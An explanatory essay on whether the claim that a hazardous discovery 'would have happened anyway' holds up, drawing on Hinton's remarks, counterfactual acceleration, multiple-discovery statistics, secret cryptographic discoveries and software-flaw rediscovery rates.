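# Would it have happened anyway? Judging whether a hazardous discovery accelerated a danger

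## What does the anyway defense claim?

Scientists who make or publish a dangerous discovery often say that someone else would soon have done the same. The anyway defense is the claim that, for that reason, the discoverer did little or no harm or deserves little blame. People argue over it in the cases of nuclear fission (which physicists reported in 1939), experiments that make viruses spread more easily, and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The defense combines a historical claim, which evidence can support or undermine, with a moral one.

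Geoffrey Hinton offered the anyway defense in a New York Times interview published on 1 May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). He said that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Hinton is a computer scientist who spent five decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Today's AI systems descend from that work. He had just resigned from Google and wanted to talk freely about the dangers. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that in 2012 he and two students built a network that taught itself to recognise flowers, dogs and cars in photographs.

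That same week Hinton gave the "standard excuse" again to Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, and added a different argument. Until very recently, he said, the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks a long way off, so working on AI was "a wise decision at the time." This second argument is about what he could have foreseen, and it would hold even if nobody else had been close to the same work. It is therefore not the anyway defense, though the two are often made together. Hinton has kept using both. On the day of his Nobel Prize in 2024 he told reporters, according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), that guilt over something one knew to be wrong differs from regret over something one would do again. Two months later, in CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*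 (2024), he said he did not have the guilty kind of regret but wished he had thought about safety earlier.

In 2023 Hinton had called the argument that it would have happened anyway an excuse, but by the end of 2025 he was relying on it. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two". He thought Newton and Einstein were different, because science would have waited a long time without them. He said he did not feel very guilty, because his choice had probably made little difference.

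A week or two is very short, and some of Hinton's own recollections cast doubt on the estimate. He told Zhao in the same conversation that perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on such ideas twenty or forty years ago, so each had a reasonable chance of finding a good one. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, which Nobel Prize Outreach recorded in December 2024, he recalled that almost everybody in computer science had thought neural networks were nonsense, and that journals had more or less refused to print papers on them. He also said that neither he nor Terry Sejnowski would have come up with the Boltzmann machine, a learning method they worked out in the 1980s, without talking to the other. None of this refutes the estimate, since someone else might have found the same method a little later, and the arrival of powerful AI may have depended more on computing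 power than on any one person's ideas. But one would not expect to find a replacement within two weeks in such a small and unfashionable field.

### Counterfactual and acceleration

A hazardous discovery is a finding that makes serious harm easier to cause, whatever the discoverer intended. Asking what difference it made means asking about a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if someone had not done a particular act.

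*Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and performs CPR on an injured person. The patient lives, but with permanent spinal damage that the better-trained paramedics would have avoided. The bystander seems to have saved a life but, compared with what would have happened otherwise, caused a spinal injury. The anyway defense applies the same comparison to harm, claiming that a discoverer who seems to have brought a danger into the world may have changed almost nothing. The example should also make people who use the defense a little uneasy, because the paramedics would have performed CPR anyway and the outcome would still have been different.

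Where the difference is one of timing, acceleration measures it:

acceleration = date the danger would have arrived without the act − date it actually arrived

If a danger arrived in 2020 but would otherwise have arrived in 2023, the acceleration is three years. Hinton estimates his own at one or two weeks. The acceleration is zero if the act did not change the date, and negative if the act delayed the danger, as an early warning might by prompting a government to take precautions. If the danger would never have arrived without the act, no finite number fits, and saying the discoverer "brought it forward" understates what they did.

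Both dates in the formula are for when the danger arrives, which can be quite different from the date of the finding. Suppose an attack needs both a certain finding and a machine that no one can build before 2030. If a researcher makes the finding in 2022 and others would have made it in 2028, the researcher has advanced the science by six years without making the danger arrive any sooner.

The actual date can usually be established, at least roughly, but nobody can observe the counterfactual date. EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning*, an encyclopedia entry by members of the effective altruism movement, notes that substantial uncertainty often remains even after the act, so an honest estimate of acceleration will usually be a range.

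The answer also depends on which act one imagines removing from history, and people are often vague about this. Hinton spoke to Zhao both of not having been around and of not having chosen the field many years ago. One could also ask about the 2012 network alone, or about the whole group. Each of a hundred researchers might be replaceable within a week or two if the other ninety-nine stay at work, but if all hundred had gone into other fields, the delay could have been decades. One therefore can't judge the group's effect from what would have happened without one of its members.

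### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says "it would have happened anyway" may mean any of four things: that the finding was bound to come at some time; that it was about to come, within months or a few years; that it would have come in the same form and into the same hands; or that the discoverer is therefore not to blame. People move from one claim to the next without noticing, usually starting with the first, which is the easiest to believe, and ending with the claim about blame.

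An invented case shows how they differ. An engineer finds a flaw in the controllers that add chlorine to the water supply in thousands of towns. Anyone who knows of the flaw can poison a town from a laptop. The manufacturer offers to repair it if she waits a few weeks, but she wants the credit, and in 2030 she publishes a full description and a program that carries out the attack. Nobody else is looking for the flaw. If she had left it alone, the manufacturer's staff would have found it in 2041, during a redesign, and repaired every controller before telling anyone.

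The flaw was bound to be found without her, but not for another eleven years, and the people able to repair it would then have done so quietly. She instead turned it into a working weapon that anybody could use. As for blame, she knew what the program could do and turned down an easy, safer course. She accelerated the finding by eleven years. There is no finite figure for how much she accelerated the danger, because without her no attacker could ever have used the flaw.

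If a rival is one month behind her, the finding is about to come anyway and her defense looks much better, but it still depends heavily on what the rival would have done. If the rival would have gone to the manufacturer, her publication did nearly all of the harm that it seemed to do. If the rival would have sold the flaw to a criminal gang, the towns may be better off for having had a public warning. How often a rival is a month behind is a factual question, and there is a long literature on multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same finding. Knowing only that a finding was inevitable helps very little, because somebody will probably find most of what there is to find given enough centuries, and the date can still matter.

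Some people treat a technology's inevitability as a reason to build it themselves, because they think it matters who controls it. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later the head of the AI company OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email emerged in a lawsuit between the two men and is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The rest of the message, in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, suggests a "Manhattan Project for AI" with a nonprofit structure so that the technology "belongs to the world". This reasoning accepts inevitability but rejects sameness. Anyone who enters a race on these grounds expects to change the outcome, so they cannot very well say afterwards that entering it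 changed nothing.

Hinton himself does not think the facts settle the matter when other people rely on them. In 2023 he told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause in AI development, because China would not stop if the West did. Yet in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) reports that Hinton was not convinced that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was right to carry on in case China got there first. These views are consistent, because someone can believe a rival will do something and still think it wrong to do it themselves. Whether the rival's willingness excuses anyone is a moral question that history alone cannot answer.

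### Four acts

"The discovery" is also too broad a term, because making a discovery, revealing that it exists, publishing the method and building tools that let others use it are separate acts, each with its own counterfactual.

The engineer could have found the flaw and told no one, which would have left the towns about as safe as before unless someone stole her notes. She could have announced that the controllers had a serious flaw without giving details. That would have been an existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done, which helps others even when the discoverer withholds the method. Specialists would have known where to look and that there was a flaw to find. Publishing the method would have saved them the search. The program went further by opening the attack to people who could never have followed a description of the method.

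Each of these acts makes the anyway defense look stronger for the next. Suppose specialists who knew the flaw existed would have needed six months to work out the rest. Once she has announced the flaw, she can truthfully say that specialists would have known the method within six months whatever she did next, but only because she announced it. Someone assessing her conduct therefore has to compare what happened both with a world in which she did none of these things and with one in which she left out only the last step. The size of the acceleration also depends on who gains the ability to do harm. The program may let specialists do harm an afternoon sooner, and a teenager with a grudge many years sooner.

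AI companies have treated building a system and releasing it as separate acts. Hinton told both Lazarus and Zhao that Google had working chatbots well before the public saw any and chose not to release them. He said this restraint lasted only until Microsoft, a competitor, got OpenAI's ChatGPT. If he is right, OpenAI's release of a chatbot had quite different effects from Google's work building them, and the argument that chatbots were coming anyway applies much better to Google's work than to OpenAI's release.

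Publishing also caused a dispute around the start of 2016, soon after OpenAI's founding. In emails that Internal Tech Emails reprinted, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, warned Musk that the plan to share AI openly was "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and a former student of Hinton's, explained to Musk that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything openly would make it easy for someone unscrupulous to build unsafe AI. Both men were building AI at the time, and their emails were about whether to share it.

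Hinton makes a similar distinction between research and tools. In the Nobel interview he called it "crazy" to release the weights of large models, the learned numbers that let anyone run a network. He argued that a bad actor who has the weights can train the finished model a little further for a harmful purpose, without the enormous cost of making one. Someone could fully accept his defense of the early research and still reject the same defense from a company that posts its weights online.

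### Why risk research is a special case

Risk research is research that aims to understand or reduce a danger but may also bring it closer. A virologist who alters a virus to learn which mutations to watch for is doing risk research. So is a computer scientist who makes AI systems easier to control, if that also makes the systems more useful and attracts funding.

Something like the second case has been in dispute for years. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Christiano pursued it as safety research. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, and critics charged that the work had done more harm than good by speeding up AI. Christiano did not find their arguments persuasive,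 though he granted that RLHF research is not automatically beneficial.

Most discoverers cite inevitability afterwards as an excuse, but risk researchers tend to cite it beforehand as a reason to start. They argue that the danger is coming whatever they do, so they had better study it while there is time. This is a reasonable argument, but it requires that the danger would come without their work and the protection would not. If others would have produced both on the same dates, the research did neither harm nor good. For example, a researcher who says that companies would have developed RLHF regardless answers the charge of acceleration but also gives up much of the credit for safety, unless developing it sooner or differently had some protective value of its own.

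Suppose, for example, that a danger would arrive in 2040 and an adequate protection in 2045, leaving the world exposed for five years. If risk research brings the protection forward by four years, to 2041, and the danger forward by one, to 2039, the exposure shrinks to two years. If it instead brings the danger forward by four years, to 2036, and the protection forward by one, to 2044, the exposure grows to eight years. The research has the same good intentions in both cases, and in both the danger was coming anyway.

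Two comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* show how people try to fill in such numbers. One doubted that RLHF had needed safety researchers, since the team that built ChatGPT would pretty obviously have done it or something equally good. The commenter thought the best argument against the early work was that safety researchers could have waited for others to do it and spent the time on methods better suited to small models. The other commenter guessed that if ChatGPT had raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 percent, it might have made AI that can do most of what people can arrive one to two weeks sooner, depending on factors such as how fast investment was already growing.

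Guesses like these leave a lot of room for wishful thinking. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, an essay on advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, observed that most of the ways such work could help lie in the future, so a researcher can reach almost any verdict on it. People will want to conclude that their own work is good on balance. A risk researcher has a motive to guess that, without the work, the danger would still arrive early and the protection would arrive late. The first guess makes the work look harmless, and the second makes it look necessary.

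## How often do scientists make the same discovery independently?

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. There are many such pairs to cite in arguing that a discovery would have happened anyway. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiple discoveries and inventions from histories of science and technology. The idea was already old. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, found that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and newspaper editors had been independently remarking on multiple discoveries for at least a century and a half.

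Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, had by then made a longer list. His *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) drew on 264 multiples that he and Elinor Barber had collected. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. In about a fifth of the cases, all the discoverers came within a year of each other, but in about a third the gap was ten years or more. Someone who discovered a weapon ten years before the next person did would therefore qualify for Merton's list, and would still have brought the weapon forward by up to a decade.

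Merton concluded that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. In a passage quoted by *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Part of his evidence came from unpublished work. Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished when he died in 1810, and others later made the same findings independently. Merton thought that other people would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries too, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them.

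*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton calling this an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", and it is hard to say what would refute it. If nobody else made a discovery, Merton could answer that they would have made it if the first publication hadn't stopped them looking. That may often be true, but someone who assumes it in a particular case has assumed the anyway defense without supporting it. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) reports critics' complaints that some cases fit the label "multiple" much better than others and that the theory doesn't explain singletons.

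### Picking apples at random

A list of multiples leaves out the singletons, and also the discoveries that nobody made, so it can't by itself show how common multiples are. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried to fill this gap in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Several hands will close on some apples and none on others. The numbers approximately follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities for it and each is unlikely to succeed:

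P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here k is the number of people or groups who independently make a given finding, P(k) is the share of possible findings with k finders, and μ is the average number of finders per possible finding. Price's tree has as many apples as there are men, so μ is 1. In that case, 37 percent of possible findings have no finder, another 37 percent have exactly one, and the remaining 26 percent have more than one. The table compares these figures, for a thousand possible findings, with Merton's list.

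| Independent finders | Poisson model with a mean of 1 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The columns agree well for two, three and four finders. The psychologist Dean Simonton fitted the same distribution to several lists in the late 1970s and argued that chance explains them better than either genius or the spirit of the age. This weakens the lists as evidence of inevitability, because in the model that fits Merton's list, more than a third of potential discoveries go unmade, whereas hardly any would if discoveries were inevitable.

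In the model, a thousand people each make one of a thousand possible findings. Together they make 632 different findings, of which 264, or 42 percent, have more than one finder. Yet any given discoverer has a 63 percent chance that someone else also makes the same finding, since 368 of the thousand people are alone in their finding and the other 632 share theirs. The percentages differ because the first counts findings and the second counts people. A finding made by four people counts once toward the 42 percent but four times toward the 63 percent.

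The lower figure is often the right one for the anyway defense, because the person accused of creating a danger is usually the one who made the discovery first. Each finding has only one first finder, so only 42 percent of first finders are followed by someone who makes the same finding independently. The 63 percent figure applies to a scientist who has a result but doesn't yet know whether a rival already had it.

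Neither figure is very reliable, because Price had to infer the top two rows of the table from the rest, and the inference only works if μ is the same for every finding. Merton's counts suggest that it isn't. In a Poisson distribution there should be μ/3 times as many triples as doubles, μ/4 times as many quadruples as triples, and μ/5 times as many quintuples as quadruples. In Merton's list these ratios give values for μ of about 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8, which should be equal. This is probably both because some findings attract many more searchers than others and because people who compile lists are more likely to notice discoveries with many claimants.

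### Counting every discovery

Measuring the real rate means taking all the discoveries in a field, famous or not, and counting how many had a second finder. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk is about 2.5 percent per project. Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 American law favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, or about one for every five thousand of the some 6.3 million successful applications filed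 over roughly the same period.

The best records come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in an archive called the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked for cases in which a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5 percent.

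In one race, two teams worked to determine the structure of an enzyme called cytochrome P450cam, joined to the protein that supplies it with electrons. A team at the University of California, Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, and it became public on 19 June. A team at Leiden University deposited its own on 3 April, and it became public on 21 August. Without the Irvine team, the world would probably have had the structure about nine weeks later. Few cases in the history of science allow such a precise estimate. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine did, so an observer in the autumn of 2012 would have expected Leiden to win.

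The 5 percent figure leaves out many rivals because Hill and Stein's main count excludes teams that were still at work when the winner published, as well as near-ties, including races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart. But scientists also tend to overestimate the competition. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a competitor was to beat them between submission and publication. The 822 who replied estimated 27 percent on average, while the records show about 3 percent. Only 9 percent of those invited replied, and those who worried more about being beaten may have been keener to do so. Even so, a discoverer's feeling that others were close behind is rather weak evidence that they were.

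All these rates are far below 42 percent. If 3 percent of discoveries are multiples, the Poisson mean is about 0.06, and the chance that someone else makes the same finding as a given discoverer is only 6 percent. Clancy calculates that if there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else will publish an idea a scientist has dropped, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is 54 to 67 percent.

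That calculation treats all ideas alike, but more important ideas tend to attract more researchers. The protein papers that came out of races drew an average of 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest, and Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If someone else has a 10 percent chance each year of finding an important idea, the chance that nobody else finds it within twenty years drops to 12 percent. The lists and the low measured rates can therefore both be right, because historians write about famous discoveries, which had the most people looking for them.

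Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched 332,518 physics papers for simultaneous discoveries. They trained a model on the citation network to place two papers close together if later physicists built on them in similar ways. The closest pairs from the same year gave them 18,417 candidates. They checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations each and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, however, the same authors had spread one finding over two papers, which left 34 independent discoveries. The figure of 34 out of 80 isn't a rate for physics as a whole, because the method had selected papers that already looked like simultaneous discoveries. The check does show that a count of similar papers could be nearly double the number of independent discoveries.

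### From two finders to inevitability

Even when two scientists are recorded as having made a discovery independently, it may be wrong to say that the world would have got it anyway, because they may not have found quite the same thing. In a passage that Whitty quotes, the historian Thomas Kuhn describes the supposed simultaneous discovery of energy conservation as only the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces that soon made up the theory. Michaël Bikard, who searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that later authors cite together, admits in INSEAD Knowledge that "some paper twins are more identical than others." With a hazardous discovery, a small difference can matter a lot. Two groups might both find a way to make a virus spread more easily, one by a method that any trained technician could repeat and the other by a method that takes years to learn. A historian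 might well list these as a multiple discovery even though they would not be equally dangerous.

Scientists who make the same discovery independently may also owe their success to the same earlier event. According to a commenter on Lipton (2011), *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, the editors of a mathematics journal received four papers within a few days in the autumn of 1984, all announcing the same new polynomial for telling knots apart. The four groups had worked independently, but all were inspired by recent work by Vaughan Jones. The commenter thought that somebody could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. If it had been dangerous, each group could fairly have said that its own paper made a difference of only days. Jones could not have said the same, because without his work all four papers might have come years later.

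Richard Lipton, a computer scientist, wrote the essay because he was puzzled that theorems so often go unproved for decades and are then proved twice at once. His colleague Ken Regan tried a Poisson model in which a proof is equally likely to turn up in any year. The theorems in their small sample had gone unproved for about 25 years on average, so under this model the chance of a second proof within a year of the first is about 1 in 25. Lipton thought real coincidences were more common than that. The mathematician Tim Gowers and other commenters objected that the chance doesn't stay constant. A problem can look hopeless until another result makes it approachable, and then several people can solve it. Whitty calls such results "unlocking ideas" and cites a 2005 breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers that led to two independent advances in 2013.

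The disagreement greatly affects estimates of acceleration. On Regan's assumptions, removing the first prover delays the theorem by 25 years on average, no matter how long people had already been waiting. If an earlier result has just made the problem solvable, the delay may be a few months. So it helps to know what had changed shortly before a hazardous discovery, and who else could have used it. Whitty suspects that multiples become rarer when a proof needs very advanced techniques, because the few people who can handle them tend to coordinate their work.

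Lipton remarked that he could understand the coincidences if even one bit of information had passed between the finders, namely that the problem had been solved. It can be hard to rule this out. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. According to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work that Buckmaster was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily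 AI-assisted proof, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

The November proof needs no outside force, so the two results are not identical either. If OpenAI is right, two groups were independently nearing a solution to the same problem. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's proof is poor evidence that anyone would have found it without him and Alpöge, because a hint about where to look may matter more than the search when the search takes only 88 hours.

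A genuine multiple shows only that the discovery didn't depend on any single finder. Merton wrote that inevitability holds only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians know who succeeded but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. If twenty groups worked on a problem and two solved it, five groups might not have solved it for a long time. A third finder matters when the first two might both have held back, as the two groups that detected neutrons from fission in 1939 might have done. About a third of the multiples on Merton's 1961 list had three or more finders, compared with 5.6 percent of Hill and Stein's races.

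The points so far weaken the anyway defense, but one supports it. Records of multiples leave out people who were about to make a discovery but read about it first and turned to something else. Hill and Stein observed part of this effect. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that were already done. They tended to widen the project and were more likely to use the rival's structure to work out their own. Their finishing dates therefore don't show when they would have finished if the rival had not published.

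Publishing a discovery does not always prevent others from repeating it, since people don't read everything. Simkin and Roychowdhury report in *Re-inventing Willis* that the branching process, a mathematical model of how a family line spreads or dies out, was discovered in the mid-nineteenth century and has been rediscovered at least six times since. Similarly, when the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 percent, according to a study that Clancy describes.

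Another way to avoid this problem is to study communities that can't read each other's work. During the First World War, scientific journals from the enemy side arrived more than a year late, and Clancy cites an analysis of paper titles in which the two sides' topics grew steadily further apart until the war ended. The separation lasted longer in the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Soviet scientists, it turned out, had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. If discoveries were as inevitable as Merton supposed, we would expect the two sides to have repeated more of each other's work. But they may have repeated the most important parts, and the Soviet and American literatures were never completely cut off from each other. Findings that one party kept secret and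 another later made independently are a more direct test.

### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

Some people who hope to do important research have looked for discoveries that would have come decades later without the person who made them, the opposite of those on Merton's list. A favourite candidate is Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hardly anyone else was looking for such a theory, and guesses about how much later it would have come without him range from about ten years to more than fifty. His special theory of 1905 is a weaker candidate, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics.

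David Hilbert, the usual example given in reply, was racing Einstein to the final equations and reached them within days of him. Hilbert could therefore have replaced Einstein in November 1915, but it doesn't follow that he or anyone else would have started the project in 1907. He joined work that began with an idea Einstein had that year, and Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had already proposed in 1913 that spacetime is curved.

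A discoverer can be far ahead of everyone else and still cause very little acceleration. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists ignored them until 1900, when several botanists arrived at similar results. Genetics would probably have begun at about the same time without him, because hardly anybody used his work in between. Whitty describes a similar case in mathematics. An 1870 book by Camille Jordan contained most of a theorem that two mathematicians proved again, independently, in 1979. One explanation is that nobody had much use for the theorem until then.

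René Laennec's invention of the stethoscope looks more like a real delay. In 1816 he rolled up some paper and listened to a patient's chest through it. Physicians had been listening to chests since antiquity, and any of them could have done the same. Perhaps earlier doctors would have gained less from it, because they knew less about how disease affects the lungs. But the materials had been available for centuries, and that evidently did not make the invention imminent.

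Clancy suspects that the discoveries least likely to have been made by someone else are those whose importance nobody saw beforehand, because hardly anyone is looking for them. If several governments are already racing to build a weapon, the first to succeed is very likely only slightly ahead of another. A researcher who stumbles on a hazard while studying something else has much less reason to think that another person was about to find it.

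## How soon do others find what was kept secret?

Secret discoveries are the nearest thing to an experiment on how long others would have taken to find something. If the first finder tells nobody, everyone else keeps searching as before, and one of them may eventually make a rediscovery, an independent finding of the same thing. If that person publishes, the time between the two findings is roughly how much sooner the public would have known if the first finder had published immediately.

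The experiment has faults. A second finder may also keep quiet, so the first publicly known rediscovery may be the third or fourth, and the true wait may be shorter than it looks. On the other hand, people often learn of an old secret only because somebody found it again and the first finder then wanted credit. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered therefore tend to be missing from the record, which makes the typical wait look too short. Secrets also leak, and a leak can be mistaken for an independent rediscovery.

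### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Anyone can lock a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient holds the separate key that unlocks it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976, along with a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical way to encrypt whole messages with a public key.

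Three men at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography before anyone published it. James Ellis wrote two papers on the idea in 1970, and the agency released them decades later, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Ellis proved only that such a scheme could exist, and the one in his proof was hopelessly impractical. But as Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* recounts, in 1973 Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson devised a method very like Diffie–Hellman.

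Outsiders therefore took six years to match the idea, four to match RSA and two to match the key exchange. Which gap counts as the acceleration depends on what GCHQ would have published. Ellis's papers contained no usable method, but they would have shown mathematicians that one was worth looking for. GCHQ's own staff took three years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, whereas the MIT group needed only about a year after Diffie and Hellman's paper. If GCHQ had released Ellis's existence proof in 1970, RSA might have appeared several years early without GCHQ disclosing any method. Academics might have taken somewhat longer than the MIT group did, since fewer of them were interested in codes in 1970 than in 1976.

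The rediscovery seems to have been independent. Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted the agency's claim to parallel invention, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had also begun work on his own scheme in 1974. So even without knowing of the earlier British work, Diffie could probably have said, truthfully, that someone else would have found public-key cryptography within a few years.

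The other secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer, for about 16 years. It is a way of attacking ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the encrypted results differ. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed and the American government had adopted in 1977, resisted the attack surprisingly well, and that small changes to the design made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that IBM's team had known of the attack by 1974 and had built DES to withstand it. They had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, because the technique would work against many other ciphers.

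This rediscovery is a little harder to call independent, because DES itself was public. Anyone could study the tables at the heart of the cipher and wonder what attack its designers had feared. The usual account is that the attack was found first and then explained the tables, but for 16 years the tables were available as a clue to anyone able to interpret them. The 16 years may also overstate how long rediscovery took. According to Steven Levy's book *Crypto* (2001), IBM worked out the attack for itself and the NSA apparently knew it already. If so, IBM had rediscovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974, and nobody outside the two organisations could have known.

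### Counting duplicate software flaws

Two well-known cases are too few to show how long rediscovery typically takes. Software flaws give a better estimate, because companies log thousands of them with dates. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something it shouldn't. People who find one often report it privately to the company, which then prepares a repair, or patch. If a second person reports the same flaw before the patch comes out, the company has a dated record of a rediscovery.

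People began counting these duplicates in response to an argument that is roughly the anyway defense in reverse. In 2004 the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that programs contain so many flaws that attackers would probably never have found the particular ones that well-meaning researchers report. If so, reporting them does little good, and the patch alerts attackers to flaws they would otherwise have missed. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, tested this on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited a finder, 14 (7.7 percent) had two or three independent finders. Ozment checked their independence by reading the finders' public reports or emailing them.

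That figure is not a yearly rate, because Microsoft's records stop at the patch. The time from first report to patch ranged from 43 to 758 days among the 14 flaws, and a longer wait gives someone else more time to find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) comes much closer to the ideal experiment. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained a private team's records of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from 2002 to 2016. The team had found the flaws, kept them secret and built the exploits. By the end, about 40 percent of the flaws had become public, including 4 percent that the team had disclosed itself. In a typical year, others found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws still in the team's stock.

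*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers many more flaws, but they were less secret. Its dataset contains 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. At least two parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier version of the study gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's testing software.

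| Study | Flaws | First finders | Share that others also found | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 | People who told Microsoft | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 | A private team that kept them secret | 5.76% (median) | One year |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 | People who told the developers | 12.7% | Until the patch |

The lowest and highest rates differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. The private team wanted flaws that would stay secret long enough to be valuable to its customers, and its experts could search where few others did. People who report flaws for a reward often use the same automatic tools on the same popular programs. The two studies also count different second finders. Ablon and Bogart's figures would not include a rival team that found one of the private team's flaws and kept it secret, and such a rival may be the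 most likely to do harm.

Some of the duplicates may not be independent. Herr and colleagues point out that when a well-known researcher reports several flaws in one program, other people look there too. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart much the same, and one compared it to small children playing soccer, who all run after the ball. But records also miss genuine duplicates. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

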